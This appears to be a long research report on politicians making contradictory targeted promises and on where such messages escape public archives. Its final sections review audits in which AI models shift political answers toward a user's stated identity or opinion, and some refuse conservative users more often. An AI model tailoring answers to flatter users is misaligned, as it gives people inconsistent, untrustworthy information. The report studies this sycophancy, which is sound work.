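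The parties presented a different picture to the wider public than to their own followers. But the coders recorded only the topic of each ad, not the position it took. If a party had promised to raise pensions in one ad and to freeze them in another, the coders would have labelled both "social issues", and the data would not have shown the contradiction.

Research on the latest elections has concentrated on how parties target voters. Votta, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, publishes a dashboard of how political advertisers target voters on Meta's platforms, and warns that the ad libraries behind it are sometimes incomplete. *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting* (Repp, 2026) combines spending data from Germany's 2025 election with interviews and an analysis of social media content. It argues that European rules have changed the form of microtargeting but not ended it. Such work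 shows where contradictions could occur, but someone would still have to read the ads in pairs to find out whether they do.

### Why so few have turned up

Perhaps politicians rarely make contradictory promises to different audiences. An ad is a written promise that any recipient can screenshot. A candidate who wants to please two groups can more safely talk to each about a different topic or leave out policy altogether, and the American and German studies suggest that campaigns often do this. The leaked recordings also suggest that contradictions are rare, since only 1 of the 12 cases was clearly one, even though the politicians believed they were speaking in private.

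The archives may also have deterred campaigns from running contradictory ads. Landgrave's experiment with state legislators showed that officials discriminate less when they expect publicity, and expecting publicity could discourage contradictions too. But a campaign determined to run such ads could have left them undeclared, and Facebook would probably not have noticed.

Another possible explanation is that contradictory ads exist but the archives can't show them. This is less convincing for crude contradictions, because if a candidate declared both of her subsidy ads, their texts alone would reveal the contradiction. Missing ads are a real problem in some countries, but much less so in the United States. Subtler contradictions are harder to find in an archive. The FDP's two messages look like an ordinary climate programme unless the reader knows that frequent travellers got one half and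 environmentalists the other, and the public archive didn't show who got which.

Outright contradictions in declared American ads are therefore probably rare. This isn't certain, because the large studies measured topics and partisanship, not contradictions, and The Markup had only the ads its volunteers happened to see. Misleading pairs of ads like the FDP's could be fairly common without anyone knowing.

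Facebook's own records could separate the three explanations, provided it still has them. They would have to include undeclared ads, the targeting of every ad, and ads from before the archive opened in 2018. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Contradictions before the archive | Contradictions since |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians rarely do it | Few | Few |
| The archive deters them | Many | Few |
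| The archive can't show them | Many | Many |

A fall in contradictory ads after 2018 could have causes other than Facebook's ad archive, such as the scandals over the 2016 election. But Facebook opened the archive at different times in different countries, so researchers could check whether contradictions fell in each country when it opened there. They would also need to check that campaigns hadn't just moved their contradictory promises to messages that no archive covers.

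Researchers could run a cheaper test without Facebook's help. They could pick 100 American candidates at random, sort each one's archived ads by issue, and have two people read every pair within an issue without knowing the candidate's party. If 3% of all candidates had contradicted themselves in their ads, the chance of finding none among the 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore be decent evidence that the true share is below 3%, assuming the readers miss nothing. The researchers could check that assumption by adding some invented contradictions to the ads. If the readers caught only half of those, finding no real contradictions would rule out only shares above about 6%.

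## Political messages that no public archive records

Ad archives cover only what somebody pays a platform to distribute, so they miss candidates' own posts, endorsements bought from influencers, private messages, emails, texts and podcasts. A politician can legally keep a promise out of the archives by using these channels instead of buying an ad. Researchers have had to find a separate way to collect messages from each channel, with very uneven success.

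### Ordinary posts after CrowdTangle

Reading candidates' public posts one at a time is slow. CrowdTangle, a free tool owned by Meta, let users follow lists of Facebook and Instagram accounts, track how posts performed and export the results. A reporter could have put every candidate in Iowa on one list and read what they told their followers about farm subsidies.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, despite protests from researchers and nonprofits (Ortutay, 2024). Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, shows how many people viewed a post and includes comments, which CrowdTangle never did. But CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) found that the library restricted exports and lacked direct links to posts. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, while Meta had reportedly let several hundred researchers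 into the new library, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. Journalists could apply only if they worked for a nonprofit newsroom or with a research partner.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended closing CrowdTangle by saying it couldn't measure how many people a post reached. That weakness mattered to anyone studying what goes viral, but it matters less to someone comparing two promises, who mainly needs their wording and dates.

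Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much the platforms' new research tools miss. They ran an Instagram account for an invented user during the 2024 US campaign and a TikTok account before Germany's 2025 election, and saved over 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended. They then searched for those posts with the research tools. About 75% of the TikTok posts were available, but only about 50% of the Instagram ones.

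The Instagram figure is out of date. It reflects a rule that limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would have hidden most local candidates. Meta cut the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower threshold would have excluded only 2.5% of the posts in the sample.

Posts that disappear are a more lasting problem. Neither company's tool includes Stories, which normally vanish after 24 hours. By early March 2025, only 54% of the political TikTok posts in the study were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Both companies also make researchers delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. So if the candidate deletes her promise to the farmers, it should disappear from every dataset whose owners follow the rules. If she had paid Meta to run the same promise as a political ad, Meta would have kept it for seven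 years.

Some researchers therefore collect posts with their own software. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that was already copying Facebook data when Meta blocked news in Canada in August 2023. Because the project had data from before the ban, it could measure the change in engagement with news outlets' pages, which fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones.

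### Asking for data under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms if they are studying "systemic risks" such as harm to elections. They can ask a platform directly for public data. University researchers and others who qualify can also apply through a national regulator for data that the public can't see. Ireland's regulator makes most of the decisions because most of the platforms have their European base there.

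The public route has produced some results, but slowly. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit based in Berlin, asked X for data on Hungary's April 2026 election, and X refused in December 2025. A lower court said it had no jurisdiction, but the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) overruled it on 17 February, less than two months before the vote. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X had to provide access without quotas until 30 June.

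The European Commission fined X €120 million in December, partly for obstructing researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to provide free access and let eligible researchers copy public data automatically. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) notes that a public tracker of applications to X had not recorded any researcher receiving direct access.

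The route to non-public data could matter more for this subject, because a platform's internal records might show which users saw which of a politician's posts. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on hidden influencer marketing and livestreams in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Ireland's regulator rejected the application the following February because it failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't proved that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority deciding the case.

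Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller on 16 September, reports that regulators had still not approved any. The law now also covers ChatGPT, which the EU has classed as a search engine, so researchers could in principle use the same route to ask for its data.

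### Paying the influencer instead of the platform

When a campaign pays an influencer to post, the platform may not receive any money, in which case its ad archive has nothing to record. US federal rules have the same gap. In December 2023 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) extended its definition of public communications to messages "promoted for a fee". The law firm Covington (2025) explains that this covers only payments to a website or platform to boost content. The rule therefore covers a campaign's $500 payment to Instagram to spread a creator's endorsement, but not the same payment to the creator for posting it.

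The Federal Trade Commission makes influencers disclose commercial deals but exempts political ones. Four states require disclosure of political deals, but only in state and local races. Campaign Legal Center (2025), a nonprofit that works on election law, petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to require it in federal races, but the FEC had not done so by August 2026.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, traced payments through campaign finance reports. Tom Steyer, a Democrat who ran for governor of California in 2026, paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each. Carlos Eduardo Espina, who has over 14 million followers on TikTok, received $400,000. He told the Miami Herald that he didn't need to label his posts because the campaign had hired him to consult on Latino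 issues rather than to post.

Steyer's campaign also had a contract worth over $870,000 with an agency that recruited less famous creators. According to a press report on a California State Senate page, the agency first offered them $10 per video, then $1,000 a month. The agency added a requirement to disclose the payments after someone filed a complaint.

Conservative programmes have worked in similar ways. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that the company Influenceable recruited young influencers to promote films and campaigns without disclosing the relationship. Some of them defended Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general then facing impeachment, after attending an event the company sponsored. Fang reported that in 2025 the company was offering up to $1,000 per post to oppose a ban on buying sugary drinks with food aid. The soft-drink industry's lobby group told The Daily Wire that it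 had not paid for any such campaign, so the client remains unknown.

The best-documented contract comes from Chorus, a Democratic-aligned programme that Wired magazine exposed in August 2025. Wired, as quoted by National Review, reported that Chorus offered creators $8,000 a month, told them over 90 influencers would take part, and required extensive secrecy about the payments. The Daily Signal reported that the contract barred creators from using the money to make content supporting or opposing a candidate without approval. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Dark Money Group Allegedly Bankrolling Democrat Social Media Influencers in Secret*, the money came from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large liberal group that doesn't have to name its donors.

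The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2026) later obtained 50 quarterly reports in which Chorus creators certified that they had not used its resources to campaign for anyone. The committee listed three posts that seemed to conflict with this, including one supporting Virginia's Democratic candidate for governor. But the certificates cover only work done for Chorus or with its resources, so a creator could have made the same video in her own time without violating hers.

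The known sums are larger on the Democratic side, but this doesn't show that Democrats pay more. California requires campaigns to report what their contractors pay subcontractors, and federal law doesn't, so spending in an expensive Democratic primary there is unusually well documented.

Even a complete record of payments wouldn't reveal a contradiction, because it would list names and sums, not promises. An investigator would have to find each influencer's posts and compare them. Even then, if one influencer told farmers that the candidate would keep the crop subsidy and another told investors that she would end it, the candidate could say that both had misunderstood her. To prove otherwise, the investigator would need the instructions her campaign gave them.

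The Times found something closer to the Internet Research Agency's opposing Facebook pages. A woman who had promoted Steyer in California appeared weeks later in videos that discussed the cost of living "here in Michigan" and encouraged people to vote for a Senate candidate there. She then moved on to Wisconsin. Records showed she lived in Missouri. Her videos don't contradict each other on policy, but viewers in at least one state were misled about who was talking to them.

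### Encrypted messages

WhatsApp can't keep a public archive of what people send each other, because messages are end-to-end encrypted and only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt them. Researchers who want to see these messages have to get them from someone in the conversation. Telegram encrypts only its "secret chats" this way, and anyone can read its public channels.

Some researchers join public groups through invitation links that organisers post online. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), Kiran Garimella and Dean Eckles did this before India's 2019 election. They collected messages from more than 5,000 political groups and had journalists check a sample of the images. About 13% of the images shared were known misinformation. But these groups accept strangers, so a campaign worker has good reason to send a message meant only for farmers somewhere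 else.

Tip lines avoid that problem by asking recipients to forward messages they want checked. A fact-checking organisation publishes a WhatsApp number to receive them, and software groups the copies so that staff can see what is spreading. Kazemi and colleagues (2022) compared messages sent to a tip line during the same Indian election with messages in public groups. The tip line covered the most popular content well, and often received it before it appeared in the large public groups.

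But people send tip lines the messages they doubt. A farmer who welcomes a promise about the subsidy has little reason to send it to a fact-checker, just as a donor has little reason to leak a promise he likes. Forwarding also removes the original sender's name, so a tip line could hold both of the candidate's promises and nobody would be able to show that they came from her campaign.

Donated messages give a better picture of private groups. In India, Garimella and Simon Chauchard asked people to share messages from their own WhatsApp groups through a tool that hides personal details. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that about 500 users in Uttar Pradesh had contributed around two million messages. Of 1,858 that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen (about 1%) contained AI-generated content. The donors chose which groups to share and presumably left out the most sensitive ones.

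All of these studies looked for false or artificial content rather than for politicians who contradicted themselves. Researchers could use donated messages to look for contradictions by recruiting people from different groups, such as farmers and investors in the same district, and comparing what local candidates had sent them. A forwarded message would still be weak evidence, but one received directly from the campaign's own number would show that the campaign had sent it.

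### Subscribing to the campaign

Email is easier to collect because campaigns want subscribers. The political scientist Lindsey Cormack has archived official email newsletters from members of Congress since 2009 in a public database called DCinbox. For *Manipulative Tactics Are the Norm in Political Emails* (2023), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues built software that automatically signed up for campaign mailing lists. It collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 senders during the 2020 US election cycle.

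Mathur and colleagues also subscribed from different parts of the country and found campaigns sending different versions of the same email to see which did better. The versions they describe differed in tactics for getting people to open the message, such as sensational subject lines, rather than in policy. This resembles the finding that candidates used Facebook ads mostly to rally supporters.

A few subscribed accounts are enough to detect such a test. If a campaign sends each of two versions to a random half of its list, two accounts will receive both versions between them half the time, and five accounts will do so about 94% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵). But if the campaign sends the second version only to past donors, none of a thousand accounts that have never donated will receive it.

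Real recipients can supply the missing messages. In 2012 the newsroom ProPublica asked readers to forward their campaign emails, and found six versions of a single fundraising message from Barack Obama's campaign. A research team could imitate the letter experiment with senators more closely by subscribing once as a farmer and once as an investor, and making a small donation from the investor's account. The team would need to keep both subscriptions going for months, because a single difference between the emails might come from a random test.

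Text messages are harder to collect than emails. Each invented subscriber needs a phone number, and American campaigns also text numbers from voter files and other campaigns' lists, which won't include a number bought for research. No collection of texts seems to be as large as the email collection, so there is little evidence about how much texts vary between recipients.

### Podcasts

Unlike encrypted messages, most podcast episodes can be downloaded by anyone, but few people search them. Donald Trump spoke to Joe Rogan for about three hours in October 2024. A candidate who gives 20 interviews of that length produces about 60 hours of audio, for audiences that may hardly overlap. The difficulty is finding and comparing what the candidate said on the same subject in different interviews.

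Software can now transcribe speech fairly cheaply. For *Audible Reckoning* (2023), Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, used it to transcribe 36,603 episodes of 79 political podcasts. She then searched the transcripts for claims that fact-checkers had already rejected. About a fifth of the episodes of Steve Bannon's show contained a false or unsupported claim.

Researchers could adapt this method to candidates by collecting all their interviews, separating their words from the host's, and comparing passages on the same issue. A person would still have to listen to the passages that appear to conflict, since a transcript may not show that the speaker was joking. Podcast ads are a separate problem because many podcasts insert them when the listener downloads the episode. Two people can hear the same interview with different political ads, and a researcher's copy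 contains only one set.

### Do ad archives push campaigns elsewhere?

If campaigns respond to ad archives by moving their messages to channels that have no archive, the archives could make politicians look more consistent than they are. The most direct evidence for such a move is about motive. A lawyer working with Chorus told creators that its structure "avoids a lot of the public disclosure or public disclaimers" that political ads carry, according to a Wired quotation reproduced in Briefly's *Dark Money Group Allegedly Bankrolled Democrat Influencers In Secret*. In June 2026 an agency working for Majority Forward, a group allied with Senate Democrats, promised a creator in Michigan that her posts would not mention the group.

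These people clearly valued secrecy, but neither remark mentions ad archives. Chorus wanted to avoid "paid for by" labels and FEC reports, which were required for political ads long before 2018. The remarks also don't show that either group would otherwise have bought ads on a platform.

Political campaigns have many reasons to pay influencers besides avoiding ad archives. Influencers cost much less than traditional advertising, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Goddard (2026), in *Political Money Is Flowing to Influencers*, quotes the Times as saying they reach younger people whom television ads are unlikely to sway. The company that hired the woman in the Michigan videos also runs commercial campaigns, which political ad archives don't cover anyway. Email fundraising was already sophisticated in 2012, six years before the archives opened, so it did not develop as a way to avoid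 them.

The evidence that bans push campaigns elsewhere is stronger. Because TikTok bans political ads, a campaign that wants to pay for attention there has to go through creators. In the case of Katie Porter, another Democrat running for governor of California, the ban encouraged this less visible form of paid message and also less visible disclosure. One influencer told the Times that he and Porter's campaign agreed to disclose his $22,000 payment in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. In seven cases, the Times found disclosures for Porter's paid posts only in a hidden section for potentially offensive comments.

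Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025, which should produce better evidence, though again about bans rather than archives. If EU campaigns now pay more influencers than similar campaigns in Britain, where both companies still sell political ads, the withdrawal is a likely reason.

To test the effect of archives alone, researchers would need to know how campaigns and businesses each divided their budgets before and after an archive opened. Suppose that influencers' share of campaign budgets rose from 1% to 9%, while their share of business budgets rose from 2% to 10% (invented figures). Both rose by 8 points, so the archive probably had little effect. If the business share had risen only to 4%, the archive or something else in politics would have to account for the other 6 points of the campaigns' increase.

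In the United States, even the first of those figures is missing for federal races, because a campaign can report one payment to an agency without saying how much of it went to influencers. Researchers could use California's filings to calculate that figure for state races in the last few elections, and to check whether campaigns that spent more on influencers spent less on ads. They could do the same for races before 2018 only if the older reports are equally detailed.

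## Testing AI models with users of different stated politics, from 2022

A researcher who subscribes to a campaign's emails as both a farmer and an investor has to wait for the campaign to mention the crop subsidy. She can ask an AI model about it directly, posing as either person, as often as she likes. Since 2022, researchers have used this method to test models for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

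### Why training can reward agreement

Developers train most chatbots partly on human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called the preference model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If raters tend to pick answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement, even though nobody intended it to.

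*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) found that models tended to give the answer a user seemed to prefer, which is called sycophancy, and that training on human ratings could make this worse. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reused three of those tests, which ask for opinions on matters with no correct answer, such as politics. Larger versions of Google's PaLM models were more sycophantic, and so were versions that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Neither greater size nor instruction tuning requires human ratings, so ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

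In these early tests, users mostly stated their views outright. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried more ordinary requests on five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked each assistant to comment on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, then asked again with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument". Feedback on the same text became more positive when users said they liked it and more negative when they said they disliked it.

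Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) further weakens the case that human ratings explain sycophancy. In three sets of ratings, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human ratings probably contribute to sycophancy, but they don't always favour flattery.

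### How the audit works

In a persona-varied audit, a researcher asks a model the same question many times and changes only the description of the user. This avoids a weakness of the paired letters to senators, which came from opposite sides but also raised different concerns.

Suppose the question is whether the government should keep the crop subsidy. The researcher first asks it with nothing said about the user, which gives the baseline. She then asks it again after the sentence "I am a farmer", and again after "I am an investor". She scores every answer on a scale from −2 (end the subsidy) to +2 (keep it) and averages the scores for each user. The shift is then

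shift = average score with the identity − average score at baseline.

If the averages are 0.2 at baseline, 1.1 for the farmer and −0.4 for the investor (invented figures), the shifts are +0.9 and −0.6.

A tester has to ask repeatedly because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model recommends keeping a subsidy in 60% of its answers, whoever asks. If she asks once as a farmer and once as an investor, she will get opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the model isn't tailoring its answers. With 50 answers for each user, a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the two users' results would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

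### Six models and a conservative Republican

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports this audit, which Törnberg and Schimmel ran in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30,990 responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. For the survey questions, they also knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

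At baseline all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the Political Compass Test, the quiz and the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most. This time they put a sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another version named a progressive Democrat.

On the Political Compass Test, a model can agree or disagree with each statement, either strongly or mildly, and has no neutral option. Törnberg and Schimmel scored the answers from −2 (strongly left) to +2 (strongly right). They give exact averages for four models:

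| Model | Baseline | Conservative Republican asks | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 | +1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 | +1.81 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 | +1.54 |
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 | +0.62 |

GPT-5 shifted by 1.54, from −1.07 to 0.47, which took it from the left of the scale to the right. GPT-4o shifted by 0.62, from −1.12 to −0.50, and was the only one of the six models to stay on the left.

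GPT-5's average shift of 1.54 points is too large to come from softened answers alone. A model that stays on the same side of a statement can move its score by at most 1 point, for example from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", while a model that switches sides can move it by up to 4. GPT-5 must therefore have switched sides on at least 18% of the statements, because 0.18 × 4 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.54. The true share is probably much higher, since few switches would go from one extreme to the other. GPT-4o's average shift of 0.62 points could have involved no switches.

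For each survey question, Törnberg and Schimmel measured whether the model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. At baseline, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 questions. When a conservative Republican asked, this fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. A 62-point drop is about 310 of the 500 questions.

A model's answer can shift from one party's typical view to the other's without changing sides on the policy. If most Democrats strongly favour a policy and most Republicans mildly favour it, a model that goes from "strongly favour" to "mildly favour" has moved from the Democrats' typical answer to the Republicans', but it supports the policy both times.

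Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the survey questions three more times, and the models mostly picked the same option in all four runs, so random variation doesn't explain these swings. A more serious objection is that a model might treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect, but they found a similar, smaller pattern when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That claim is much harder to mistake for an instruction.

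### Do models accommodate conservatives more?

By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the conservative sentence moved the answers eight times as far as the progressive one (0.081 against 0.010). This could mean that models adapt more readily to conservatives, but it may also be that a model that already answers like a Democrat can't move much further left.

The survey results fit a ceiling effect well, because the two shifts were fairly similar as a share of the largest shift possible. With a progressive asker, the share of answers closer to Democrats rose by 10 to 17 points, out of a possible 23 to 30. Going roughly by the middle of each range, the progressive sentence moved the share by 13.5 of a possible 26.5 points (51%), and the conservative sentence moved it by 45 of a possible 73.5 (61%).

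The measure behind the eightfold figure leaves models even less room to move closer to Democrats. It records how far a model's single answer is from the whole spread of Democrats' answers, which one answer can't match. If 70% of Democrats choose option A and 30% choose option B, a model that already picks A can't get any closer to them. The figure is also unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. In the average of four runs, the progressive sentence didn't change the models' average distance from Democrats, so no meaningful ratio could be calculated.

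Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left at baseline moved furthest to the right for a conservative user (a correlation of 0.80), as a ceiling would predict. This adds little evidence for a ceiling, because there were only six models and some of the correlation is automatic. If two models end up in the same place, the one that started further left has moved further.

### Who the models think is asking

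Törnberg and Schimmel offer another reason why telling a model that the user is progressive changed its answers so little. A model given no information about the user may already answer as if a progressive had asked. A left-leaning audit score might then reflect answers suited to a progressive audience, much like the show that Goffman's performers put on for outsiders.

To test this, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models named the option Democrats favour 75% of the time and the one Republicans favour 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, the models described the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst,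 and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

The models evidently associate such questions with researchers, but it's less clear that this makes them lean left. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed the unnamed asker at 3.9, almost in the centre. When the user was a retiree or "an ordinary American", the answers moved away from Democrats by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If the models had mainly been tailoring their answers to a progressive academic, the retiree should have got noticeably different answers, unless the models assume that retirees want progressive answers too. Some of the 75% may also come from models naming the answer they would have given anyway.

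Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that a fully neutral prompt exists, and they don't claim that the left lean would disappear with one. A baseline is therefore useful for measuring shifts, but it doesn't show a model's true opinion independent of audience.

### A label or an opinion

A user who says she is a conservative Republican hasn't said what she thinks about the question. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested labels and opinions separately on 13 models:

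- o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI)
- DeepSeek-V3.1
- Llama 3.3 70B
- Qwen3-32B
- Mistral Small 3.2
- Gemma 4 31B
- GLM-4.7
- Granite 4.1 8B
- Kimi K2.5
- MiMo-V2-Flash
- Nova Lite
- Phi-4

Fu and colleagues wrote 450 policy dilemmas with the help of GPT-4.1, each with a short, neutral news item, and had the models comment on the news in up to 200 words. In one condition, the model also received a description of the user's political group, one of nine that Pew has identified among Americans. In another, it received a first-person opinion with no identity attached, and in a third, it received both. A panel of three AI models scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers subtracted the baseline score to get the shift.

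All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's group when given the user's political label, even if the user expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but models that responded more to labels tended to respond less to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B's answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users differed by 4.6 points with a label and 10.3 with an opinion. Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points with a label, but with an opinion they differed by 5.2 points in the opposite direction, further left when the user argued for the right. An audit that used only stated opinions would not have shown how strongly Kimi K2.5 responds to labels.

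When a user's political label conflicted with the position they argued for, the models' answers sometimes followed the label. When a user from the group Pew calls Committed Conservatives argued for a left-leaning position, the answers from Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b still moved almost 7 points to the right. Similarly, a farmer who opposed the crop subsidy might get the answer a model associates with farmers.

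The size of these shifts is less certain than their direction. The prompt told the model that it was writing for a user with this background, which comes close to asking for a tailored answer. When people scored 100 of the answers, their scores correlated only moderately with the AI panel's (0.63). Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own, to see if it would make their answers steadier. The persona changed a model's starting position but had little effect on how far its answers shifted for different users.

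### Results on newer models

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) presents POLI-SHIFT, a set of tests whose results include the newest models covered here. The tests cover ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, with baseline questions from national election surveys. The ten models include GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, none of which is its developer's flagship. The other seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Command A and Falcon 3 10B.

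For the test of user identity, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography before each question, such as one describing a liberal Black man in his 40s with a secondary education. They made 2,700 biographies by combining different politics, races, genders, ages and levels of education. Stated politics had by far the largest effect in all eight models with usable data. The table shows how far each model moved towards the user's side on a five-point scale, compared with its answers to a politically neutral user.

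| Model | Liberal user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Command A | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

In six of the eight models, the liberal user had the larger effect, the opposite of Törnberg and Schimmel's result. The choice of comparison may explain some of the difference. A model told "I am politically neutral" might move towards the centre, leaving more room for a liberal user to pull it left. The questions were also different. Even so, the eightfold figure doesn't establish that AI models in general adapt more to conservatives.

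GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 moved less than the open-weight models, but this doesn't show that newer models are less sycophantic. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested both with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the largest swings in Törnberg and Schimmel's study came from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer. Comparing two generations from the same developer is a better guide to progress. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did this for two open-weight families, and in both the newer model responded more to the user's politics. Stated politics accounted for 37% of the variation in Gemma 3 27B's answers that other factors left unexplained, compared with 23% for Gemma 2 27B. The figures were 22% for Llama 4 Scout and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B, though those two also differ in size.

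Refusals also complicate the comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 17.9% of the questions with biographies. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to give a usable answer to 41%, even after several attempts, and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers excluded the model. If a model answers liberals and refuses conservatives, it treats them differently, but that difference won't show up in a shift calculated only from the answers.

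### What the developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own political bias tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions for each topic range from an angry liberal wording to an angry conservative one. Those on border policy include a complaint about "racist border militarization" and a claim that the country is being invaded. A version of GPT-5 scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and amplifying the user's slant.

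OpenAI's models were nearly objective on calm questions and moderately biased on angry ones. Angry liberal questions had the strongest effect. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in political ones.

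Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had helped both sides equally well:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
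| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Neither test has users with different stated politics ask the model an identical question. OpenAI varies the wording, which can reveal the user's politics but also changes what the user is asking. Anthropic varies the request, so a model can write a good essay for each side, as asked, without contradicting itself. Anthropic's main score could reward tailoring. A model that told a farmer to support the subsidy and an investor to oppose it might look perfectly even-handed if its arguments were equally detailed.

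Three of the models were also in Törnberg and Schimmel's study, but the results differed. GPT-5 scored much higher than Llama 4 Maverick for even-handedness, but its survey answers moved further than Llama's did when the user was a conservative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, but a single sentence about the user moved its answers from the left to the right of the Political Compass Test. Anthropic tested it with the standing instructions from its own app, which ask for balance on political questions, while Törnberg and Schimmel used no such instructions and required a one-letter answer. People who use the app may therefore see smaller shifts than Törnberg and Schimmel found.

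### Contradiction or emphasis?

A model's average score can shift between audiences without the model contradicting itself. For example, it might strongly agree with keeping a subsidy when answering a farmer and mildly agree when answering an investor. If it agrees when answering the farmer but disagrees when answering the investor, its answers count as a contradiction by the same test applied to politicians' promises, provided that the model wasn't role-playing and the difference persists when the researcher repeats the question.

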